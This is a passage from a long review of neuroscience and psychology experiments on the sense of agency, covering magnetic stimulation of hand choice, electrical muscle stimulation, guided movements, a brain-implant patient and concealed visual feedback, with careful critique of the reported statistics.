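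Neither abstract gives the size of the bias. The philosopher Winfried Löffler, in *What Naturalists Always Knew about Freedom*, calls the 1992 result a weak statistical link. In *The effect of transcranial magnetic stimulation on movement selection* (Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett, 2003), responses faster than 200 milliseconds made up 7% of the motor cortex trials. Even if the pulse had determined the hand used in all of them, people would have chosen the same hand anyway in about half. As a rough upper limit, the pulse could therefore have changed the choice in three or four of every 100 trials.

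Sohn and colleagues thought 7% was too few for proper statistics and the 200-millisecond limit was arbitrary. They also pointed out that the experimenters moved the coil into place before each pulse, so participants knew which side would be stimulated and might have favoured one hand for that reason. Ammon and Gandevia's participants could not foresee the direction of the current, but some took between two and five seconds to respond, which is a long time for a single pulse to keep influencing a choice. Their left-handed participants also favoured the opposite hand from the right-handed ones, which is hard to explain as a direct effect of the current.

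Looking only at fast responses creates a further problem, because a pulse that only speeds up one hand can look like a pulse that changes the choice. Suppose that a person chooses each finger in 50 of 100 trials, with or without stimulation, and that one response with each finger normally falls within the time limit. If the pulse speeds up the finger on the side opposite the coil, so that six of its responses now fall within the limit, that finger will account for six of the seven fast responses, even though the person still chose each finger 50 times. These numbers are invented, but they fit the finding that fast responses made up 7% of motor cortex trials and less than 2% of the others. The slower responses would then be 44 with one finger and 49 with the other, a difference that a small study would easily miss.

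### A failed replication

Mark Hallett co-wrote both the 1992 paper and the 2003 study that failed to reproduce it. For the later study, he and his colleagues tested 11 right-handed volunteers, who each took part in at least one of three experiments. They told the volunteers to respond as quickly as possible, without repeatedly choosing the same hand or alternating regularly. In the first and third experiments, six people each had a coil on both sides of the head, and the pulse came from either side at random. As a control, some pulses went into the air, at least 5 centimetres from the scalp.

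| Experiment | Where the pulse went | Opposite hand chosen, all responses | Opposite hand chosen, fast responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: pulse 5% below the twitch threshold | Motor cortex | 45% | 45% (53 of 119) |
| 1 | Air | 47% | 45% (62 of 137) |
| 3: pulse 5% above the threshold | Motor cortex | 48% | 38% (16 of 42) |
| 3 | Prefrontal cortex | 46% | 45% (23 of 51) |
| 3 | Air | 48% | 42% (32 of 76) |

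"Fast" meant under 200 milliseconds in the first experiment and under 300 in the third, because the stronger pulses slowed people down. (The paper reports 49% for the fast air trials in experiment 1, but its counts work out to 45%.) People did not choose the opposite hand more often when the pulse reached the motor cortex than when it went into the air.

The second experiment repeated Ammon and Gandevia's arrangement with five people, but counted only responses within one second. If the pulses worked as the earlier study suggested, people should have chosen the right hand more often when the current was set to stimulate the left side of the brain. They chose it in 53% of those trials and in 57% of trials with the current set to stimulate the right side. Sohn and colleagues attribute the small majority of right-hand choices to right-handed people's ordinary preference for that hand, and suspect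 that handedness also explains the odd results in Ammon and Gandevia's left-handers.

Six people is a small group, but the first experiment had more of the relevant fast responses than the 1992 study. They made up a quarter of its motor cortex responses, compared with 7% in 1992. If the trials are treated as independent, the difference between motor cortex and air in these fast responses has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points. A strong bias would probably have shown up, but a slight one might not have. The instruction to mix the hands may also have hidden a bias, since someone who notices that she has been favouring her right hand can compensate by using her left more.

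### Other currents and other parts of the brain

Hallett tried again in 2019 with a different method. In *Dual-hemispheric transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over primary motor cortex*, Thirugnanasambandam, Contreras-Castro and Hallett passed a weak, steady current between electrodes above the left and right motor cortex. This is supposed to make brain cells more or less ready to fire, which might make one hand easier to move. The researchers recruited 13 people but analysed only ten, because three had followed a sequence or let the previous trial guide them instead of choosing at random. The current had no effect on the group's choice of hand, although two of the ten showed a change. The team did not check whether 15 seconds of current had altered the motor cortex, so this is weaker evidence against an influence than the 2003 study. They suggest that influencing a choice of movement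 may require acting on areas that work before the motor cortex does.

The posterior parietal cortex is one such area. In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of posterior parietal cortex affects decisions of hand choice* (2010), Oliveira, Diedrichsen and colleagues asked people to reach quickly for a target with either hand. Most people use the left hand for targets on the far left, the right hand for those on the far right, and either hand equally often somewhere in between. A pulse to the left parietal cortex 100 milliseconds after the target appeared made people use the left hand more, mostly for targets in that middle region. MDedge's *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Affects Hand Choice* reports that the ten right-handed participants used the left hand 4% more than with no pulse and 5.2% more than after a pulse to the right side. The right-side pulse had no reliable effect.

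Here the pulse made people use the hand on the same side more often, because it disrupted the brain's planning instead of prompting a movement. Oliveira and colleagues think that the brain prepares a reach with each hand at the same time and that the two plans compete. People took slightly longer to start when the target lay where either hand would do, as expected if the plans were then closely matched. A pulse that weakens the plan for the right hand sometimes switches the choice to the left when the plans are closely matched, but it has little effect when one plan is much stronger.

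Later attempts to influence the same area have had mixed results. Hirayama, Koga and colleagues (2021), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex*, gave 16 right-handed people ten minutes of direct current. The participants used their left hand more afterwards, but only when the current ran in one direction. Fitzpatrick, Dundon and Valyear (2022), in *Hand choice is unaffected by high frequency continuous theta burst*, registered their predictions in advance and chose a sample of 20 based on Oliveira's effect. They gave 40 seconds of rapid pulses before the task and found no change in hand choice. Neither team repeated Oliveira's experiment exactly, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues suggest that the pulse may have to arrive while the person is planning the reach.

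Conflicting results are common in this kind of research. Héroux, Taylor and Gandevia (2015), in *The Use and Abuse of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation to Modulate Corticospinal Excitability*, surveyed 47 researchers who had used magnetic stimulation to make the motor cortex more or less excitable. Depending on the method, only 45–60% of them had obtained results similar to the original ones. The survey did not cover hand choice, but it is a reason not to rely on a single small study until others have repeated it.

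### What people felt

Brasil-Neto and colleagues write in their abstract that participants were unaware of the bias, and conclude that one can influence how a person prepares a movement "without disrupting the conscious perception of volition". They do not mention in the abstract what they asked participants, or whether participants rated how free each choice felt. Ammon and Gandevia do not mention awareness in their abstract. Sohn and colleagues report no question about awareness either, but they also found no influence that participants could have noticed.

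Later writers described the finding as stronger than it was. In *The mind's best trick* (2003), Wegner wrote that participants "reported consciously willing the movements", but people can be unaware of a bias without reporting anything about their will. Löffler notes that the brain researcher Gerhard Roth, citing Wegner, then wrote that the 1992 team had caused finger movements that people called "willed". Löffler objects that the researchers had told everyone to move a finger, so the pulse caused no action and affected, at most, which finger people used. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* (Kansala, Cicek and colleagues, 2026) describes people "unwittingly exposed" to stimulation who could be "reliably induced" to move the opposite finger. But the participants knew about the stimulation, since the click of the coil was their signal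 to move, and the effect was mostly confined to a small share of their responses. Kansala and colleagues do not mention the failed replication when they describe the experiment.

The later study that comes closest to a positive result for the motor cortex does include people's explanations of their choices. In *Alterations in Brain Activity Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Lawson, Spivak and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people five minutes of slow, repeated pulses, which are meant to make the motor cortex less active. The participants then chose between pairs of nearly identical pictures of objects such as paper clips, pressing a left key with the left hand or a right key with the right. After stimulation on the left, they chose the left picture in 60% of trials, compared with 49% after sham stimulation. After stimulation on the right, they chose the right picture in 58%, compared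 with 47%.

After each choice, participants had five seconds to explain it. They mentioned colour, size, shape and so on about as often after real stimulation as after sham, and were no more likely to say they were not sure. The researchers had asked them to choose at random, then asked a question that presupposed a reason, which may have prompted answers that look like confabulation. Participants gave the same sorts of reasons after sham stimulation, when nobody was steering them. The sound of the coil also came from one side, and the researchers cannot rule out that this, rather than the current in the brain, caused the bias.

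### Shifting the odds of a choice

Suppose Lawson's effect is real, and the stimulation raises the share of choices for one side by about 11 percentage points. If it only ever pushes people toward that side, it changes about 11 choices in every 100 and leaves the rest as they would have been. A participant who says "I would have picked that one anyway" is then right about 89% of the time. If she says that nothing was influencing her, she is wrong, but she has very little evidence of the influence, because each choice comes with a normal intention, a normal movement and the expected feedback whether or not the stimulation changed it.

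A participant would have to count her choices to discover the bias. Suppose a pulse raises her use of the right hand from 50% to 60%. A statistician comparing trials with and without the pulse would need nearly 400 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A participant who is trying to respond quickly, keeps no tally and does not know which pulses are real could not do this by introspection. It is therefore unsurprising that Brasil-Neto's participants were unaware of a bias, and we can infer little from this about whether the experience of choosing is reliable.

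None of the experiments on hand choice came close to making the pulse determine every choice. If one had, a person whose right hand moved after every pulse on the left would have seen the pattern within a few trials, since ten such matches in a row would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times. She could also have tested it by deciding beforehand to move her left hand and finding that her right hand moved anyway, much as Delgado's patient found that he could not keep his fingers straight. If she had still felt that she was choosing freely, her sense of agency would have failed remarkably.

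A bias also makes it harder for researchers to learn how a steered choice feels, because they cannot tell which choices the pulse changed. They can only compare average ratings with and without the pulse. Suppose that people rate ordinary choices at 90 out of 100 for freedom, and that the pulse changes one choice in ten. If people rated the changed choices at 0, the average would fall to 81, which a careful study could detect. If they rated them at 70, the average would fall only to 88, and the researchers might well conclude that people had noticed nothing.

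## Movements made or shared by machines: muscle stimulation, guided limbs and brain implants

When a magnetic pulse biases a choice, nobody can tell which choices it changed. Machines that move the limb largely avoid this problem, because researchers can record when the machine acted and when the limb moved. In electrical muscle stimulation, a current from electrodes on the skin makes the motor nerves underneath fire, and the muscle contracts. The brain has sent no command, so the comparator model implies that the movement should feel imposed, as when a doctor lifts someone's arm. *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) quotes a participant in an earlier study who found it "so remarkable to see my hand moving without my intention".

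It is less obvious what people should feel when a machine produces a movement they were about to make anyway. Their own command is already on its way, and the feedback they expect arrives slightly early, so whether they notice should depend on how early it arrives.

### Taps that came early

Kasahara and colleagues asked 12 people to tap a target on a touchscreen with the ring finger as soon as it appeared. Unaided, they took 267 milliseconds on average. In each of 50 trials, a single electrical pulse bent the finger at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. Participants then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). Two vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling of the current, which might otherwise have revealed the pulse.

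The average rating was 1.25 when the pulse came just as the target appeared and 6.81 when it came about 300 milliseconds later, but by then people were tapping anyway and the pulse saved no time. Between these extremes, the average was 5.13 for taps up to 80 milliseconds earlier than the person's usual reaction and 1.89 for taps 160 milliseconds earlier.

The researchers fitted a curve to all the ratings. If *g* is the number of milliseconds gained and agency runs from 0 to 1, the curve is

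agency = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (*g* − 77.6)))

On this curve, a tap that gains no time scores 0.79, one that gains 40 milliseconds scores 0.65, one that gains 80 scores 0.49, and one that gains 160 scores 0.20. The claim in the paper's subtitle of faster reactions "without compromising agency" is too strong, since the curve has already fallen to about half at the 80 milliseconds the researchers recommend. The average of 5.13 looks better because it includes taps that gained much less. Participants also differed. The ratings of one, who reported being confident throughout, dropped steeply at a certain point, while those of another, who reported doubts about the answers, declined gradually.

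A second experiment, with 12 new people, fixed the pulse at 160 milliseconds after the target, which should make the tap about 80 milliseconds faster. Participants either tried to tap or were told to relax and let the pulse do it. The finger reached the screen at about the same time in both cases, so the pulse was probably what moved it. Yet people rated the tap 1.1 on average when relaxing and significantly higher when trying to tap. They gave their highest ratings, 6.4 on average, to taps they made themselves while a weaker current only tingled. Part of the difference between relaxing and trying may be reasoning, because someone who has just relaxed as instructed has an easy reason to answer "I did not do it". The lower ratings for pulses that came too early are harder to explain this way, because people were trying to tap in those trials too.

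The best evidence that some people missed the pulse comes from their comments. After the first experiment, eight of the 12 made remarks suggesting that they had felt in control of taps that the pulse had triggered. One said that when giving a rating of 7, "I did not notice that I was moved by the EMS" (electrical muscle stimulation). In many of those trials, the stimulation had moved the finger first. Another person had noticed the pulse but felt that it and the movement "get integrated". These comments were recollections from the end of a session, and the researchers did not ask after each tap whether the person had felt a pulse.

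The mistake was also narrow. The participants wanted to tap and would have done so a moment later, and Kasahara and colleagues mention that people still pressed the screen after the pulse had already made their finger tap it. So although they were right that they were making a tap, they were wrong about what had first brought the finger to the screen.

These results count against the view of Schreiner and colleagues that the feeling of control depends only on whether the result matches the goal. When a pulse came as the target appeared, it made people tap the target, as they wanted to, but they gave it almost the lowest possible rating. One participant said of a very early pulse, "it moves before I do". The feeling of control seems to depend also on whether the movement happens when people were going to act.

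### Stimulation during a movement already under way

Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding and explicit sense of agency*, let people choose when to move, whereas Kasahara's participants waited for a signal. In the main experiment, 17 people held a switch down with a finger, released it whenever they liked and pressed it again as fast as they could. Releasing the switch triggered a pulse of muscle stimulation after 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 milliseconds. An earlier group had taken about 123 milliseconds to press again without stimulation, so the pulse usually came before the person's own press.

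After each block of 15 presses, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed that they had caused them. The median was 4 or 5 at most timings and 3 when the pulse came at the moment of release. These ratings were all well below those for unaided presses with a harmless tingle, and well above those for presses that the current produced while the person did nothing. At 20 milliseconds, the median was about three points higher than for these involuntary presses. A rating of 4 for a whole block could mean that each press felt partly the person's own, or that some felt entirely so and others not at all.

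The low rating at 0 milliseconds has a plausible mechanical explanation. The pulse bent the finger while the person was still lifting it, so the machine briefly worked against the person's movement. The press also took longer to follow the pulse than it did at rest.

Nagai and colleagues also measured intentional binding. People judged the press to be significantly closer to the tone that followed only with stimulation at 20 milliseconds, which the researchers chose as the best timing. But the average shift was 23 milliseconds both at this timing and in unaided presses, where it was not significant only because people varied more. With stimulation at 60 milliseconds, the average shift was 31 milliseconds. The tone seemed to come early in every condition, including when people did nothing. The binding results are therefore a poor reason to single out 20 milliseconds, and the ratings did not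 peak there either.

In a last experiment, ten men pressed the switch in response to a light, with the pulse always 20 milliseconds after release. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those for unaided presses. Ten people are too few to rule out a difference, but the men had all used muscle stimulation before, unlike the previous group, and the timing never varied. People may come to accept a machine's help as part of their own movement once they know what to expect. Practice with stimulation can also affect later unaided movements. Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021), in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time Directly After Removing EMS*, found that people reacted 8.1 milliseconds faster without stimulation after training with stimulation timed to preserve their sense of agency.

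### Steered walkers and guided hands

A machine can also redirect a movement it did not start. In *Cruise Control for Pedestrians* (2015), Pfeiffer, Dünte and colleagues steered people by electrically stimulating the sartorius, a long muscle across the front of the thigh. When the leg swings forward, the current rotates it slightly outwards, so the foot lands pointing in a new direction. This turned walkers by about 16 degrees per metre, enough for a right-angled turn in under six metres. The stimulation had no visible effect on someone standing still, and a walker could cancel it by turning the leg the other way.

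The researchers hoped that such systems would eventually guide people without their awareness, but they write that users of this one still perceive the signal. The Independent's *New invention zaps people's legs with electrodes to guide them through streets* reports that the students who tested it described the guidance as unconscious, and that one compared it to cruise control, which he or she could override but was happy to leave on. That student had therefore noticed that the machine was steering. The researchers' and students' accounts could both be true if walkers felt the current without attending to each change of course. But a newspaper's paraphrase is weak evidence, and it doesn't establish whether the turns felt like their own.

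Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, collected ratings for a similar kind of guidance. Their 22 participants used a motorised handle to move a cursor to one of three targets. In one block of trials the motor pushed the handle towards the correct target, in another towards a wrong one, and in a third it did not push. The push began 200 milliseconds into the movement, lasted 300 milliseconds and peaked at 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water.

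People rated their control over the cursor, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.76 with no push, 0.68 with a helpful push and 0.56 with a misdirected one. The researchers calculated that participants had supplied 77.4% of the force that moved the handle when the push was helpful and 80.3% when it was misdirected. People felt more control with the helpful push than with the misdirected one, although they supplied slightly less of the force. This finding is tentative because the difference in ratings fell just short of statistical significance (p < 0.07). Only the drop from no push to a misdirected push was clearly significant.

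A push that strong is hard to miss, and Endo and colleagues don't report asking whether people noticed it. The experiment is still useful because participants nearly always reached the right target in every condition, even when the motor pushed them off course, so the interference on the way probably lowered the ratings.

Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016), in *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, tested more directly whether the steps between an action and its result matter. Participants learned that one key produced a high tone and another a low one. They then pressed one of the keys with their hand out of sight, while a robot hand on the table moved either the same finger or a different one. They then heard either the tone they had learned to expect or the other one.

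When the robot moved the same finger, the 16 people in the first experiment judged that the expected tone followed sooner than the unexpected one, after an average of 397 milliseconds compared with 444. When it moved a different finger, whether the tone was expected made no reliable difference. The researchers conclude that people keep track of each step, so an expected result adds less to their sense of agency if an earlier step has gone wrong. But when the tone was expected, which finger the robot moved had no reliable effect. The researchers also assume that judgements of time reveal agency, which critics dispute.

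### Control that was not there

In *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand* (Bashford and Mehring, 2015), people felt control over a virtual hand that they did not control. Each of 36 volunteers wore a cap of electrodes and saw the hand projected on the table between their own hands. The researchers told them that a computer would detect when they imagined the hand closing and would then close it. In fact, the cap had no connection to the hand, which closed at random in 80% of the trials in which participants tried to move it.

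Most participants reported control, and the median answer was one step below "strongly agree" on a seven-step scale. Seven of the 36 gave a neutral or negative answer, and Bashford and Mehring suspect that some of them had realised that the movements had nothing to do with their thoughts. Eight participants later returned and imagined the same movement while watching the hand close, this time knowing that there was no connection. None of them felt control, so imagining the movement and then seeing it was not enough unless people also believed that the two were connected.

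All three of Wegner's conditions held here. The thought came first, it matched what happened, and the cover story left no other likely cause. The 20% of failures would have raised little suspicion, because people would expect a computer to misread the brain sometimes. A participant could have discovered the trick by sometimes imagining nothing and seeing that the hand closed just as often.

This is a false positive about an outcome. A random program controlled only what the participants saw, and nobody's body moved involuntarily. Their answers may also repeat what the researchers had told them. Someone who believes that a device reads her brain will say that she controlled the hand through it, whatever she felt.

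### A man whose hand moved through an implant

In people with a working spinal cord, it is hard to separate the command to move from the movement that follows. Three papers report on a man in whom the two could be separated, because damage to the spinal cord in his neck had paralysed his hands. Surgeons had implanted 96 electrodes in the hand area of his left motor cortex, and a computer program, the decoder, learned to recognise from their signals which hand movement he was attempting. A sleeve of electrodes on his forearm then stimulated the muscles to produce that movement. He was an expert user, so he knew that a machine carried out his movements.

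In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (2022), Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues used this system to produce either the movement he attempted or its opposite. On each trial, he tried to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb, when cued. Once the decoder had recognised the attempt, the system moved his real hand (which he could not see), a virtual hand shown over it, or both. After each trial he said whether he had been in control.

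| What the machine moved | Movement compared with his attempt | "Yes, I was in control" |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual hand only | Same | 93.8% |
| Virtual hand only | Opposite | 5.2% |
| Real hand only | Same | 97.5% |
| Real hand only | Opposite | 8.8% |
| Both | Both the same | 100% |
| Both | Both opposite | 7.6% |
| Both | Real hand the same, virtual hand opposite | 68.9% |
| Both | Real hand opposite, virtual hand the same | 52.2% |

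When only his real hand moved, he said yes in 97.5% of trials if it obeyed him and 8.8% if it did the opposite, so he was 11 times as likely to say yes when it obeyed. By that measure, his judgement of agency was very good evidence of whether the machine had followed his command. His judgement was much weaker evidence when he also saw a virtual hand doing what he had intended, because he then said yes in about half the trials in which his real hand had moved the wrong way. His injury had weakened the feeling in his hand, and he may sometimes have been answering about the virtual hand.

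The cue is a bigger problem because it told him which movement to make. He could answer correctly just by comparing the cue with the movement that followed, and so could anyone watching. The opposite movements were also large errors. A machine that closed his hand slightly sooner or more firmly than he intended would have been a harder test.

Activity in his motor cortex differed between "yes" and "no" trials from about 300 milliseconds after the decoder had recognised the attempt. Most of this difference probably reflected whether the movement was the right one. After the researchers controlled for this statistically, signals from the motor cortex still predicted his answers and how confident he was, but accounted for at most 3% of the variation. Once the stimulation had moved his real hand, activity in the motor cortex resembled the hand's actual movement more than the one he had attempted.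 He still rejected 91% of the opposite movements, so some record of what he had attempted must have survived elsewhere, if only as a memory of the cue.

### Removing the intention, the movement or the effect

Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, tested the same man again, this time removing one part of an action at a time. He held a ball and squeezed it whenever he felt the urge, and a tone sounded 300 milliseconds after his hand began to close. As he did this, he watched a dot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each trial, he reported where the dot had been either when he first intended to move, when his hand moved, or when the tone sounded.

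In the complete version, he intended to close his hand, the stimulation closed it, and the tone followed. To remove the intention, the researchers told him not to imagine moving and closed his hand at a random time. To remove the movement, they switched off the stimulation, so his attempt set off the tone while his hand stayed still. In another version, the hand closed but no tone followed. They also tested how he timed a stimulated movement alone and a tone alone. He made each kind of judgement 50 times.

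| Version | When he judged that he intended to move | When he judged that his hand moved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 597 ms early | 526 ms early |
| No intention | – | 355 ms early |
| No movement | 796 ms early | – |

The times are relative to when the hand began to close, or would have begun to. He judged every event to be about half a second earlier than it was, perhaps because of his injury or his years of using the implant, so the differences matter more than the times. In the complete version, he judged that the intention came 71 milliseconds before the movement. Compared with that version, the movement seemed to come 171 milliseconds later when there was no intention, and the intention seemed to come 199 milliseconds earlier when there was no movement. Leaving out the tone did not reliably change when he judged the intention or the movement to occur, and his timing of the tone stayed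 about the same with or without an intention or a movement.

Noel and colleagues interpret this as a new form of binding, in which an intention and the movement it causes seem closer together in time. Retrospective inference could produce the same pattern. Intentions are hard to time, and the participant's reports of when he intended to move varied about one and a half times as much as his reports of the other events. If he partly inferred the time of his intention from when his hand moved, the two would seem closer together whenever both occurred.

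Neurons in his motor cortex became active when he intended to move, even if his hand stayed still. This was expected because the decoder used the same electrodes to detect the attempt. Their average firing rate peaked at roughly 5 to 8 spikes a second, about a third of a second before the hand would have moved. When the stimulation moved his hand and he didn't intend to move, the peak was higher, about 20 spikes a second, and came about a third of a second after the movement began. The tone had no effect on firing.

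On average, the burst of activity accompanying an intention began within a few tens of milliseconds of when the patient said he had intended to move, with an estimated uncertainty of about 120 milliseconds either way. Earlier research in other patients had found activity in areas further forward in the brain 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before the reported intention. The link with individual neurons is weaker. The activity of eight of the 66 correlated with the reported time of his intention, but about three would do so by chance at the usual statistical threshold.

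The researchers never asked him whether he had closed his hand himself. In the version without an intention, he would almost certainly have said no, since they had just told him not to try. The experiment therefore shows how an intention changes when a movement seems to happen, but not whether he could have mistaken the machine's movement for his own.

Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, reanalysed the trials in Serino's recordings in which the participant's real hand and the virtual hand moved in opposite ways. They examined a slow rhythm of about eight cycles a second in the motor cortex. Whether he later said that he had made the movement depended partly on where this rhythm was in its cycle (its phase) about a quarter of a second before the hand moved. The strength of the rhythm made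 no significant difference. In the recordings from the clock task, a similar phase was associated with judging the movement to be earlier. The team also found a link between rhythms before a movement and ratings of agency in healthy people who used an interface with scalp electrodes.

The trials were in random order, so the rhythm could not have contained information about which hand was about to go wrong. When the evidence conflicted, his answer therefore depended partly on a brain state unrelated to what the machine would do. When both hands did the same thing, their movement explained almost all of his answers.

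### When the machine does what the person was about to do

People may miss outside control most easily when it agrees with what they were about to do. All the participants knew that a machine was involved, which is relevant when testing this idea against the results.

| Study | What participants knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Kasahara and colleagues | A current would move the finger | When the pulse would come |
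| Nagai and colleagues | The current might press the switch before they did | The purpose of the experiment |
| Pfeiffer and colleagues | Electrodes on their legs would steer them | – |
| Endo and colleagues | They were holding a machine's handle, and the cursor lagged behind it | Which wrong way a misdirected push would go |
| Caspar and colleagues | The robot hand was separate from their own | Which tone would follow |
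| Bashford and Mehring | A computer moved the virtual hand | Their brain activity had no effect on it |
| Serino, Noel, Bertoni and their colleagues (the man with the implant) | Stimulation carried out all his hand movements | In Serino's experiments, which movements the machine would reverse |

The muscle stimulation experiments support the pattern best. People gave the same pulse at the same moment a higher rating when they were trying to tap than when they were at rest, and the rating fell as the pulse came further ahead of their own reaction. The guided reaches also support the pattern, but less strongly. Matching the person's goal was not enough, since people disowned taps that hit the target too early and felt less control when a push interfered on the way to a target they reached anyway. The sense of control seems to depend on whether the movement matches the one the person planned,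 including its timing.

Even when the machine's help was well timed, people usually felt less agency than when they acted alone. Their ratings, in the middle of the scale, suggest that they often sensed the help and, on average, did not mistake the machine's work entirely for their own. But they knew about the electrodes, which gave them a reason to attribute part of the action to the machine. People who didn't know a machine was involved might have given higher ratings.

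The results from the man with the implant seem to be the most striking support, but they don't show that he would have failed to notice a machine doing what he wanted without his command. He nearly always claimed movements that matched his attempt and rejected those that did not. When the movement matched, the machine was carrying out his command, so he was right to claim it. His answers do show that people notice when a machine does the opposite of what they want.

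Researchers could use the implant to find out. In Noel's recordings, the decoder's output began to differ between intended and unintended movements an average of 1.1 seconds before the hand closed. Researchers could let the man choose when to close his hand and, in a random half of the trials, have the machine close it shortly before his command was complete. They would ask him after each trial whether he had closed his hand himself. If he said yes equally often in both halves, that would mean he couldn't tell whether the machine had waited for his complete command.

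## Experiments that secretly change what people see of their movements

Everyone in the machine experiments knew about the electrodes, handles or implants. Psychologists had long used a simpler method to interfere without people's knowledge. They left the hand alone and changed what the person saw of it.

### Another person's hand

In 1963 the Danish psychologist Torsten Ingemann Nielsen asked people to draw a straight line while they looked down at their hand. On some trials, a mirror secretly showed them an experimenter's hand instead, drawing a line that drifted to one side. *Visual capture of gait during redirected walking* recounts that people took the hand for their own and, without knowing it, steered their real hand the opposite way to correct the drift. This could not change the line they saw, because the experimenter was drawing it.

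Brøsted (2002), in *Fremmedhånd-eksperimentet, kropsskema og kropsbillede*, repeated the experiment in Copenhagen and recorded what people said about it. Each person sat in a dark room, put a gloved hand into a box and looked in through a funnel at the top. A lamp lit the inside for two seconds at a time, long enough to trace a printed line. The experimenter wore the same kind of glove and sat behind a curtain, supposedly to keep facial expressions from influencing anyone. Each person drew eight lines. They saw their own hand only on the third, and on the other seven they saw the experimenter's hand go astray. The first 24 participants were 20 film and media students and four women in treatment for bulimia. Brøsted avoided psychology students because they might have expected a trick.

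After the first line, people laughed without knowing why. They said their concentration had slipped, they were nervous or they had lost control of the hand. From the second line on, some blamed themselves, saying they were clumsy or no good at this sort of thing. Others blamed the equipment, suggesting odd paper, the gloves, a tilting surface, a broken pencil or a hidden magnet. When they saw their own hand again on the third line, most said they were getting the hang of it or things were back to normal.

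The participants who called themselves clumsy were sincerely explaining a mistake they had not made. Others suspected a magnet, having noticed that something outside them was interfering without knowing what it was. One woman trusted what she felt in her arm over what she saw. She felt her hand going straight but saw it going sideways, so she concluded that the experimenter was cheating her and said of the crooked line, "I didn't do that!" Like the others, she did not guess that the hand she saw was someone else's.

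Another woman left her hand at the starting point and drew nothing, but saw the experimenter's hand draw. "It was as if I wasn't drawing," she said, "but of course I was!" Her experience was correct, but she judged that she had drawn because of what she saw. This is a false positive about a whole movement, but it comes from one person on one trial. Brøsted was reporting early impressions and chose quotations to illustrate contrasting reactions, so the quotations don't show how common each reaction was.

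### A line that turns

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, replaced the experimenter's hand with a computer, which let them control the size of the error. Each person traced lines straight ahead on a tablet with a stylus. A mirror hid the hand and reflected a computer screen, so the person saw the line appear roughly where the hand was. On normal trials, the line matched the movement exactly. On the other trials, the computer rotated the line to the left or right by up to 10 degrees.

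Suppose the computer turns the line 10 degrees to the right. To see a line that runs straight ahead, the person has to move her hand 10 degrees to the left. If the line is 20 centimetres long, her hand will end up about 3.5 centimetres to the left of where she was aiming. People made this correction smoothly. But when the researchers asked them which way their hand had gone, they largely ignored its real path and answered as if it had followed the line they saw.

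The computer altered the line on only some trials, and people's hands moved differently on those trials, so the computer clearly caused the difference. It did this by giving people an error to correct with their own movements, without pushing their hands.

The simplest version of the comparator model has trouble explaining this result. The brain must have registered a mismatch to correct the line, yet people did not become aware of what their hands were doing. A defender of the model could reply that the correction removed the visual error, so that by the end the only mismatch left was between what people felt in their arm and what they saw. In addition, the researchers asked about the direction of the hand, and a person can be wrong about that without being wrong about whether she was in control.

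People can notice that a virtual body isn't following their movements and still miss how their own movements change in response. In *Body ownership increases the interference between observed and executed movements*, people tried to draw straight lines while a virtual body, seen as if it were their own, drew ellipses. They noticed the mismatch, and some of the time they felt as if they were drawing ellipses. After the session, they said they had really drawn lines, as instructed, but measurements of their hands showed that they had drawn ellipses.

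The size of error that people tolerate depends on the setting. *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which turning a virtual arm by 22 degrees did not reduce the sense of agency. That angle is more than twice the largest that Fourneret and Jeannerod used. Participants saw the arm from the virtual body's viewpoint, which may have made them readier to accept it.

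### Recognising one's own hand

Daprati, Franck and colleagues (1997), in *Looking for the agent*, asked people whose hand they had seen. Participants made simple finger movements with the hand out of sight while watching a gloved hand on a screen, either their own or an experimenter's. In the hardest trials, the experimenter made the same movement as the participant. Healthy people mistook the experimenter's hand for their own in about 30% of these trials, patients with schizophrenia in 57%, and patients who also had delusions of influence, the belief that someone else controls one's actions, in 80%.

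Healthy people rejected the wrong hand in about 70% of these trials, even though the gloves and movements matched and only small differences in timing and form could have shown that the hand was the experimenter's. The patients' errors are surprising because people who believe that others control their actions might be expected to disown their own movements, but these patients claimed movements that weren't theirs.

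A copied movement also differs from the original in unknown ways. *Defective recognition of one's own actions in schizophrenic patients* describes a later experiment that used a computer-drawn hand, so the researchers could set the difference exactly. Participants moved a joystick while the virtual hand moved at an angle to their own movement or after a delay. When the hand was delayed, patients with and without delusions of influence both made more errors in recognizing their own movements than healthy people did. When it moved at an angle, only the patients with these delusions made more errors.

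People moved in all these trials and were asked whether the hand they saw was the one they had moved. Those who answered wrongly were mistaken about a picture of a hand, but they may still have been right that they had moved, and about how.

### How small a change people notice

Researchers often report a detection threshold, the size of change that people notice on a fixed proportion of trials. Virtual reality experiments have measured thresholds for whole-body movement. As someone wearing a headset walks towards a virtual tree, the computer can slowly turn the scene. To keep heading for the tree she has to turn as well, so she walks a curve across the real room while it looks to her as if she is going straight. Engineers call this redirected walking and use it to fit a large virtual world into a small room.

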